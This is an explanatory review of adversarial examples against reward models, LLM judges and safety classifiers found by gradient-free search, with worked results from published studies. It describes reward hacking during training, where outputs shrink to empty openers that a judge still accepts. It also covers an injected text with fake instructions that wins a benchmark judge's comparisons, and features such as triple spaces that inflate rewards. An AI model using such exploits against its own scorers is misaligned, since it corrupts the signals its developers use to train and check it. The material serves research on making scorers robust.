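# Adversarial examples against reward models found by gradient-free search

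## Reward models, safety classifiers and what counts as fooling them

A scorer is any model whose output rates a text. Developers of large language models (LLMs) rely on three kinds. A reward model is trained on human preferences to assign a number to a response to a prompt. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to give a verdict or a grade on a response. A safety classifier, also called a guard, decides whether a text breaks a content policy. Scorers can rate far more text than people can, but they are less careful and make mistakes. An adversarial example against a scorer, or exploit for short, is a text whose score is much better than its true quality or safety warrants.

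Someone who has a scorer's weights, the numbers set by training, can search for exploits by using derivatives of the score to identify which words to change. In a gradient-free search, the searcher works without derivatives, submitting texts and using the returned scores to choose the next ones. Methods range from random sampling to training a second language model on the scores. Such searches have turned up a reward model at the top of a public ranking that scores gibberish above a careful answer, and LLM judges that accept a single colon as the solution to a maths problem. How serious such a result is depends on whose judgment shows the score to be wrong and how much of the scorer the searcher could see.

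### What the scorers return

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the standard design. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the labels to the numbers:

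P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) is the reward for response a, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 4 gives about 0.98. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding the same constant to the rewards of every response to a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward of +30 means nothing on its own and can't be usefully compared with a reward of +10 on another prompt. To show that a reward model has gone wrong, one needs a second response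 to the same prompt. The formula also makes assumptions that people's actual preferences violate, so a reward model has some error even before anyone attacks it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of these assumptions, including that a single number captures what people want and that preferences are never circular.

LLM judges vary more. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on them, defines a judge by its inputs, which are the texts to evaluate and a context of instructions, criteria and examples. The judge grades a single text, gives a preference between two, or ranks three or more, and it may add a written rationale. The simplest judges answer yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that receive a question, a known correct answer and a response, and return YES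 if the response agrees with that answer. A training program then turns YES into a reward of 1 and NO into 0.

Underneath the verdict there is still a continuous quantity. A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the decision of a yes/no judge as the gap between two of them:

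F = z_No − z_Yes

The judge answers "No" when F is positive and "Yes" when F is negative. Two wrong answers can both get a "No" even if one has F = 5 and the other has F = 0.1, but a very small change of wording might change the second "No" to a "Yes".

Safety classifiers can use the same arithmetic with different words. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a platform for running guards, takes the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" at the first output token and computes

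p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

and it flags the text when p(unsafe) reaches a threshold τ. Dividing through by e^(z_unsafe) turns the right-hand side into sigmoid(z_unsafe − z_safe), which has the same shape as Bradley–Terry. In all of these cases an exploit pushes a difference between two numbers in the wrong direction.

Whether a text gets past a guard depends on where someone sets the threshold. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), for prompts in Bangla, refuses at an unsafe probability of 0.43 in its research setting and at 0.35 in a setting meant to catch more. A harmful prompt that scores 0.40 therefore gets through in the research setting but is refused in the other, although the model is the same. Other guards have more elaborate rules. *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each category of harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a probability at every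 token of a response. Its developers found that a single threshold reacts to isolated spikes, while a rule that waits for a long run of high values can't fire on a short harmful answer. Their rule fires on one very high value or on two successive values above a lower threshold.

Commercial services may return both a verdict and numerical scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. In the example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not.

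### What depends on the scores

Other systems act on these scores without human review. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores higher. Training can't distinguish a better response from one that exploits an error in the reward model, so it reinforces both. Researchers call it reward hacking when exploiting these errors raises the score but the responses don't improve.

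Zhao and colleagues found their exploits without an attacker, while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became openers with nothing after them, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept returning YES.

Scorers are also used in best-of-n selection, where a system samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This favours answers that the scorer happens to overrate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that providers use guards to enforce policy on prompts and responses, and that researchers use them to measure how often attacks on chatbots succeed. Fooling a guard can therefore let harmful text out and make measurements of how much gets out inaccurate. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than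 as automatic decisions to block.

### Four ways to say that a score is wrong

A score can be wrong only relative to a reference judgment, which may be a human label, a stronger model's opinion, or a known answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit definition in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They count an attack on a reward model as successful if it produces two responses to a prompt such that the target model scores the first above the second, while a "gold" reward, meant to represent human values, ranks them the other way around.

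Published work uses at least four versions of this idea. The examples below are invented.

1. A rejected response outscores the chosen one. *The rejected response names Sydney as the capital of Australia; after someone adds four typos it scores 2.3, against 1.9 for the response that names Canberra.*
2. Nonsense outscores a good answer. *For a question about boiling an egg, "lamp lamp ]] Tuesday of of" scores 12 and a clear recipe scores 7.*
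3. A judge accepts a wrong answer. *The sum is 17 + 25; the judge returns NO for "41" and YES for "41, checked twice".*
4. A feature raises the reward while a stronger judge dislikes it. *Answers that end in a row of asterisks earn 0.8 more on average than the same answers without them, and a stronger judge prefers the plain version nine times in ten.*

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use the first. They start from pairs that every reward model in their comparison already ranks correctly, edit the rejected response, and count a success when it scores higher than the chosen one. Starting from correctly ranked pairs ensures that they don't attribute a model's existing errors to the attack.

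The nonsense criterion comes from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which compares each attack response with an answer that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote to the same prompt. On the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's stronger attack averaged +43.78 and the GPT-5 answers averaged +17.48. Neither average is meaningful on its own, but the gap of about 26 is, because both cover the same prompts. All 800 attack responses beat their GPT-5 references. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat them, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to just any noise.

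For yes/no judges, the usual measure is the false-positive rate, which Li and colleagues define as the share of previously rejected wrong answers that the judge accepts under attack. For a safety classifier, the counterpart is a text that human labellers call harmful but that scores below the threshold. Classifiers can also make the opposite error. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to help with. This is a nuisance for developers, but it isn't an exploit, because the text gets a worse score than it deserves.

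The fourth criterion concerns a feature rather than a particular text. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite responses into pairs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in feature A. R(A) is the average difference in reward, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. An advantage of this criterion is that a single odd text can't satisfy it, but it depends on the rewriter changing nothing else and on the stronger judge being right.

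### How the criterion changes the result

An attack's success rate can depend on how success is defined. Bukharin and colleagues noticed that two similar responses can satisfy their basic definition by chance, so they added a stricter one in experiments with a simulated gold reward. It requires the attack response to score above the average ordinary response on the target model and nearly two standard deviations below it on the gold reward. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the basic definition and on none by the strict one. The attack developed by Bukharin and colleagues succeeded on 100% of them by both definitions.

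How a study pools its attempts matters just as much. Li and colleagues report that the median exploit string flipped about 30% of the answers it was tried on. They also report false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but these rates count an answer as flipped if any string in a large pool flips it. Both figures are correct, but an attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion) may not show which way of pooling produced it.

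A higher score may also be correct, because an edit can really improve a text. Tamber and colleagues concede this for one of their attacks, in which a second language model proposes replacement words that fit the context. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, and the rejected response complies. After 195 word swaps it outscores the refusal, which counts as a success for the attack. But the edited version now contains phrases to the effect that the generator should be almost useless, that sharing such content is dangerous and that producing it is illegal. The response is still bad, and ranking it above a clean refusal is still an error, but some of the rise in its score was probably deserved.

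The same problem arose in one of Li and colleagues' experiments. They searched for strings that would flip the verdict of Omni-Judge, a model built to grade maths answers, and found 526 candidates. Of these, 491 contained the correct answer, so accepting them was reasonable. Each of the remaining 35 worked on only one prompt. Counting all 526 would have overstated the number of exploits fifteenfold.

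The reference judge can be fooled too. Bukharin and colleagues had their attack on the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B assessed three ways:

| Who compared the responses | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Four human annotators | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| Llama 405B | 24% |

Their explanation is that LLM judges are fooled by some of the same texts, so a model used as a referee undercounts successful attacks. That fits this case, but LLM judges can also overcount. Of TextFooler's attacks on another reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, humans counted 20% as successes, DeepSeek-R1 56% and Llama 405B 2%. The human figures rest on only 50 samples per method, but the small sample doesn't explain gaps this wide. It seems safest to treat a success rate judged by a single LLM as a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

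Researchers who build judges often check them against OpenAI's GPT-4o as a gold standard, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o itself accepted responses consisting only of punctuation at rates of up to 35%. Criteria that can be applied without a stronger model avoid this problem. For example, a person can see that a colon doesn't solve an equation and that a page of token fragments doesn't answer a question.

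### What the searcher can see

Attacks also differ in the access they assume, and four levels cover most of the literature.

A searcher who sees only the verdict learns whether a text passed, but not how close it came. Some guards print a label such as "Safety: Safe" and expose no probability, so attackers have only the verdict to work with. That is enough to try a list of stock phrases, as Zhao and colleagues did. A searcher who sees the score can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt and build on the near miss. Zhang and colleagues train their attacking model using only the reward model's scores, and Wang and colleagues likewise need only inputs and outputs. The next level of access is the scorer's output probabilities for every possible next token. The last is the weights, which also give access to the internal activations and gradients. Tamber and colleagues include one attack that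 needs the weights, HotFlip, which uses gradients to propose token swaps. Others in their paper make random typos or ask a separate language model for replacement words, and then check only the score.

A gradient-free method searches without computing gradients. Black-box access means being able to send inputs and read scores or verdicts, without seeing the weights or internal activations. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, but a gradient-free search can need more than a judge's verdicts. Li and colleagues' gradient-free search, for example, builds its candidate strings from the judge's next-token probabilities, starting with the 300 most likely tokens, and ranks them partly by the gap F. Someone who sees only YES or NO could not run this search, although they could try the strings it has already found.

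The Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked has public weights, so they could have used gradients but chose not to. Their method does use one internal part of the reward model, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Anyone can download an open model's tokenizer, but an attacker facing a closed commercial scorer might have to guess it.

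## Exhaustive search and random sampling

The simplest gradient-free search scores a batch of texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores don't affect which texts it tries, so it can score the whole batch at once. The batch may contain every possible text of some kind, or only a random sample.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Scoring every possible answer is feasible if the answers are short enough. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Each model is based on either Google's Gemma 2, with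 a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3 family, with about 128,000. The tokens include whole words, word fragments in many languages, emoji, pieces of code and runs of blank space.

The highest-scoring entries mostly look sensible. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope". A Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first, with "love", "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The lowest-scoring entries differed more between the models. They were words for violence, slurs and profanities for the Gemma-based model, and mainly fragments of code for the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the first was trained for harmlessness and the second for helpfulness. However, they report in a follow-up paper that the developer used the same preference data for both, which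 is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

By the criteria of the previous section, hardly any of the top tokens are exploits. The Gemma-based model scored "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although the question calls for a noun. It also gave 4.22 to "sonder", against 4.56 for its top token, "LOVE". A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, so it is an odd choice for the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues repeated the search with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest". The "best" scores closely matched the "greatest" ones, but the "worst" scores weren't simply the reverse. Many tokens scored low on both "best" and "worst", and a few scored high on both. These few included "depends" and "impossible", which are defensible answers to both questions, and "sonder", which is harder to defend.

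The wording of the question also changed which differences between words affected the score most. Differences among positive words moved the score more than differences among negative words in eight of the ten models with "greatest" and in nine with "best". With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, though only five models clearly showed the reversal. The researchers point out that human raters usually say which of two responses is better, not which is worse. They suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, where safety training needs them to be sensitive.

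Common words also scored higher than rare ones. The association was statistically significant in all ten models for the "best" prompt, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. The association was then significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. Positivity therefore accounts for much of the effect in the "best" prompt but none of it in the "worst" prompt. A reward model is supposed to measure quality, so favoring common words is a bias. It probably comes from the underlying language model, which was originally trained to predict common text.

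The most troubling errors concern people. Both models described above gave words for some minority groups some of their lowest scores. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. Christian and colleagues compared the models with human opinion using a website where about 12,500 visitors had ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts in pairs. "Black people" came roughly 200th in the visitors' ranking and 6,600th in the average model's. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and the site's question was a little different, but that doesn't seem enough to explain such a gap. The researchers attribute it to these words appearing disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data. Because reward models work by comparison, a response that is scored too low can lose to a worse one, although the low score isn't an exploit by itself.

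In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the test from three prompts to 54 on the same ten models, scoring words from lists compiled by psychologists. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off, and it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to bring the two close together. A quirk found by exhaustive search may therefore come from the pretrained model, and cleaning the preference data may not remove it.

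### Why exhaustive search stops at one token

An exhaustive search of one-token answers is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring one for a given prompt, which no sampling method can guarantee. But the search time grows exponentially with the length of the answer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000² ≈ 16 billion pairs and about 2 × 10¹⁵ triples. If a reward model could score 10,000 responses per second, searching all the answers to a single prompt would take 13 seconds for one token, 19 days for pairs and more than 6,000 years for triples.

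Christian and colleagues therefore switched to a gradient-based attack for longer strings. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts from a string of fixed length and uses the gradient to propose token swaps. On the small Gemma-based model, GCG produced a string for the "greatest thing" prompt made of the mark for bold type and "LIFE.", with a score of 9.4. That is nearly 5 points above the best single token, which implies a preference of over 99% under the Bradley–Terry formula. People are unlikely to prefer bold "LIFE." to "LOVE" so reliably.

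When the search could use more tokens and the prompt didn't ask for a one-word answer, it found strings that are easier to call exploits. One high-scoring answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" is a jumble that ends "This famous response WINS!" Many of the best strings were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. Strings of code fragments scored badly on every prompt, as they had in the one-token search. GCG can get stuck, so higher-scoring strings may exist.

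### Sampling from a generator

Most responses that matter are hundreds of tokens long, so a search can score only some of them. Picking tokens uniformly at random works poorly because almost every string is noise, and Zhang and colleagues' random strings never outscored a real answer. Best-of-n sampling is also a random search, but a language model writes the n candidates, which confines the search to plausible text.

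Researchers measure how far this selection moves the output away from the generator with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response y, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable y is after selection than before:

ln [ P_selected(y) / P_generator(y) ]

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the selected responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of 0 means that selection does not change the distribution of responses.

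For best-of-n there is a simple formula, which follows from looking at ranks instead of scores. Let u be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)), which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the highest of n uniform draws, the average of ln u is −1/n. This gives

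KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 4.5 nats for n = 256, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.7 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. Real generators produce duplicate responses, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound. In the extreme case where a generator always answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?", the best of a thousand samples is also "4", so the true divergence is 0, while the formula gives 5.9.

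### When more samples make the answer worse

A higher n always raises the expected score of the chosen response, but not necessarily its quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

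Gold reward first rose with n and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over an unselected response, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to nothing at d = α/β. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. The useful part of the curve is cheap to reach, and the ruinous part can be very expensive. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held.

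Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's score wouldn't explain the fall in gold reward. Picking the highest score would partly select for lucky noise, but the expected gold reward would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy might reward length, and selection would eventually reach answers that are long but no better. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence with generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger generator didn't make the problem worse.

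An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is itself a reward model. If it shares a flaw with the proxies, a response that exploits the flaw counts as good. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid this by using questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 responses per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and selected with an open reward model called OASST:

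| Test | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues also tested whether unusual responses are the cause. They trained a small network to imitate the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Its imitation is poor on unusual responses, so they subtracted its error from the score as a penalty. This raised accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the response with the smallest error gave an accuracy of 22.1%. The results support Gao and colleagues' explanation, at least for this reward model.

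True reward doesn't always rise and then fall as n grows. In a simple counterexample from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a scorer adds the same constant to every true reward. It is wrong about every response but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that selection favours. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) worked out which curves are possible in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem allows other shapes. Under its assumptions, true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can improve steadily, decline steadily, improve then decline, or decline then improve.

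The height of the peak, where one exists, depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't find a clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward grew extremely slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). In the theory behind the fit, doubling the attainable gain requires raising M to the fourth power. The slow growth is more certain than its exact form, because plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels on the smallest proxy. The same theory implies that the best amount of divergence to allow during selection also grows only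 with log M.

A similar curve appears even without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs. It used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality and found that a formula closely related to Gao and colleagues' fit well.

### A random search against an LLM judge

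Random search can also change one text repeatedly, a little at a time. The best-known use of this method against LLM judges is by Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They targeted AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. They entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction, and which any human judge would give a win rate of zero.

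The researchers had ChatGPT write persuasive texts, such as claims to have met every criterion, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a text by hand that imitates the layout of the judge's own instructions. It contains an instruction to disregard the outputs above, a fake instruction to "Output nothing", and fake empty outputs. If the null model's text comes second, the judge tends to treat the two answers as equally empty and pick the first label, which the text has assigned to the null model. If it comes first, the reference model's real answer appears to violate the fake instruction. This text alone had a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time.

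Only then did the search begin. Zheng and colleagues put a string of tokens in front of the handmade text and improved it as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the string and replace its token with a random one.
2. Insert the new text into the judge's template for each of ten public instructions, and add up −log p(null model wins).
3. Keep the change if the total is no higher than the best so far; otherwise undo it.

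After 384 rounds, the win rate was 86.5%. The search never used the benchmark's instructions, so the string wasn't fitted to them. The search required the judge's output probabilities, not only its verdicts.

With this judge, then, the handmade text accounted for most of the win rate, and the search added about ten points. With Llama 3 models as judges, the search accounted for most of it. The handmade text won 2.9% of comparisons on the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.4% on the 70-billion one, and a longer search of 8,192 rounds raised these to 95.4% and 95.1%. The researchers suspect that the Llama models were too poor at following instructions to be misled by the fake ones. The string was still attached to the handmade text, so the experiment doesn't show what random search could do without it. Against GPT-4, an optimized string without the fake layout was ineffective.

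Two simple defences failed. Searching on paraphrased versions of the judge's template still produced a 92.1% win rate on the official template with the smaller Llama judge, and a filter for improbable text did not catch the handmade version. These win rates apply to the 2024 judges and templates, so a benchmark with a newer judge would need a new test. However, Zhao and colleagues' results with GPT-4o a year later show that the underlying problem persisted.

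### What sampling almost never produces

Best-of-n can only choose among texts that the generator writes. If the generator produces a certain kind of failure with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. For a failure that occurs once in a million responses, 60,000 samples give a chance of about 6%, and a 95% chance requires 3 million samples. Gibberish is far rarer. A string of 20 tokens, each of which the generator would choose one time in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰.

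Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching "very locally" around the generator. The generator limits this search even for one-word answers. When Christian and colleagues ranked tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt by their probability under language models instead of by reward model score, "The" and "A" were near the top of many lists.

This restriction makes best-of-n safer to use but weaker as a test. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that outputs that are improbable under the generator are more prone to reward hacking. A system that picks the best of 16 samples will seldom draw such outputs. But a reward model can pass a test with thousands of samples and still give very high scores to texts the generator is unlikely to produce. An attacker doesn't have to draw texts from a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues placed a jumble of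 brackets, code and word fragments before their fake instructions, a string no chatbot would plausibly write. They found it by keeping each change that helped and building on it.

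## Evolutionary search guided by a language model

Zheng and colleagues' random search worked on one text at a time and swapped in random tokens. An evolutionary search keeps many candidates at once, and if a language model proposes the changes, the new candidates are readable text. The candidates can be responses, but they can also be descriptions of features that a scorer might overrate.

### The evolutionary loop

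Evolutionary search takes its terms from biology. The population is the current set of candidates, and a candidate's fitness is the number that the search is meant to increase. Selection determines which candidates survive or produce new ones. Mutation changes one candidate, and recombination, or crossover, merges two.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) includes a simple version with all of these parts, which looks for strategies that exploit loopholes in an environment:

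1. Score every strategy in the starting population.
2. Pick two parents at random, with probability proportional to their fitness.
3. Have a language model combine them into a child, then have it mutate the child.
4. Score the child, add it to the population and drop the lowest scorer.
5. Return to step 2.

If three strategies have fitness 6, 3 and 1, a draw picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so weak strategies still contribute occasionally.

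Researchers used evolutionary search to fool image classifiers long before anyone tried it on reward models. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images using the classifier's confidence as the fitness score. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced patterns that no person would recognize as digits but that the classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. Against a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object, median confidence reached 22% after 20,000 generations when they evolved pixels directly, and 88% after 5,000 generations when they evolved small networks that draw regular patterns.

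### Evolving descriptions of features

Wang and colleagues also evolve candidates that are more compact than the scorer's input. Each is a short description of a feature that a response might have, such as "Triple spaces between words". If the reward model favours that feature, anyone can use the description to write responses that exploit the model.

They wrote 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had a language model generate user prompts for each. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. Skywork-V2-8B belongs to the same family as the model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish.

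Another language model proposes the first descriptions. Wang and colleagues show it several answers to the same prompt, sorted by reward, but they reverse the rewards so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to have scored lowest. The language model then lists features that are more common among the apparent low scorers. Reversing the rewards steers it towards flaws that the reward model may be rewarding. Wang and colleagues merge near-duplicates and start the search with 64 descriptions.

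To test a description, a language model adds the feature to existing answers, because too few answers already contain the rarer features to allow a comparison with answers that don't. Its instructions are to change as little as possible, keep the length, style and tone, and leave any mistakes in place. Comparing each rewritten answer with its original gives R(A), the average gain in reward, and J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature.

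The search looks for a high R(A) and a low J(A). In the main runs it had five rounds, each with these steps:

1. From the second round on, a language model writes four variations of every surviving description. It sees the description's history and the rest of the population.
2. The search merges duplicates and draws new prompts, 16 in the first round and 32 in later ones.
3. It measures R(A) for every description, old and new, and drops up to 40% of them, starting with the lowest and sparing those above 0.
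4. It measures J(A) for the rest and drops up to 30%, starting with the highest and sparing those below 0.5.
5. It keeps the 16 descriptions nearest the Pareto frontier, or 10 in the last round.

Measuring R(A) first saved money because calls to the Claude judge were the main cost. The search has no recombination step, although the model that writes the variations can reuse ideas from other descriptions.

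A feature is on the Pareto frontier if no other feature does at least as well on both measures and better on one. Suppose feature X has R = 3.0 and J = 0.45, Y has R = 1.2 and J = 0.02, and Z has R = 1.0 and J = 0.30. Z is off the frontier because Y has a higher R and a lower J, meaning the judge disfavours Y more. X and Y are both on it because X has the highest R and Y has the lowest J. The search selects every feature on the frontier, then every feature on the frontier of those that remain, and repeats this until it has enough. If one of these layers has more features than are still needed, the search selects those with the highest R. Ranking by reward alone would favour features like X, which the judge only slightly disfavours, over blatant errors like Y.

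### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The search found a bias toward triple spaces on questions about politics. Putting three spaces between words raised the reward by an average of 1.00 to 1.27, depending on which of three models did the rewriting. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 predicts that the higher-scoring version will be preferred 77% of the time, but the Claude judge preferred the spaced-out version in about 2% of pairs.

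Triple spaces appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers, so the description can't simply have come from looking at high-scoring answers. Mutation probably produced it. Best-of-n would almost never have produced an answer with triple spaces.

The effect depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics and found a clear gain on 11, a clear loss on 7 and no clear effect on 2. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 for answers about conspiracy theories and by 2.31 for answers about the model's own consciousness, but lowered it by 2.20 for answers to Python questions and by 3.68 for drafts of workplace emails. It is therefore too general to say that extra spaces raise the reward, and testing only on emails would have suggested the opposite.

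The other main finding is that made-up details can raise the reward. The search found this on questions about plausible events that never happened, where a good answer admits that it can't confirm them. Adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or organization raised the reward by 1.10 to 1.29, but the judge preferred the answers with these additions in only 8% to 18% of pairs. In one pair, the question is whether a newspaper published a correction, and the original answer says that it can't provide such information. The rewritten answer adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", called the story false.

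Wang and colleagues think a description found this way may describe a special case of a broader bias in favour of hallucinated content. In a follow-up on the broader bias, they also told the rewriters not to change whether the answer refuses or complies. Otherwise, a rewriter might turn a refusal into an answer, and the reward could rise for that reason alone.

### Which candidates survived testing

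A search that picks features by their scores will pick some that scored well by chance, so the selected features need a test on new prompts. Seventeen descriptions from 7 of the 20 topics reached this test. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each rewrote the test answers, because any one of them might change more than the feature being tested.

Each rewriter's pairs give a p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no bias. Wang and colleagues wanted at least two of the three rewriters to show the effect, so they doubled the middle p-value. They then multiplied it by 17, the number of candidates they were testing. This is a Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm low. For example, p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.4 would give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, which is under their threshold of 0.01. They did this once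 for the reward model and once for the judge.

Ten of the 17 passed both tests. Three passed only the reward model's, two passed only the judge's, and two passed neither. The ten come from five topics, since no candidate from the Python or TikTok topics passed both. Some examples show what the tests catch and miss:

| Feature | R(A) with each rewriter | J(A) with each rewriter | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
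| Triple spaces | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Both |
| Suggests a mental health professional (conspiracy theories) | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Both |
| Encourages gathering evidence (conspiracy theories) | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Both |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" (Python) | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Reward model only |
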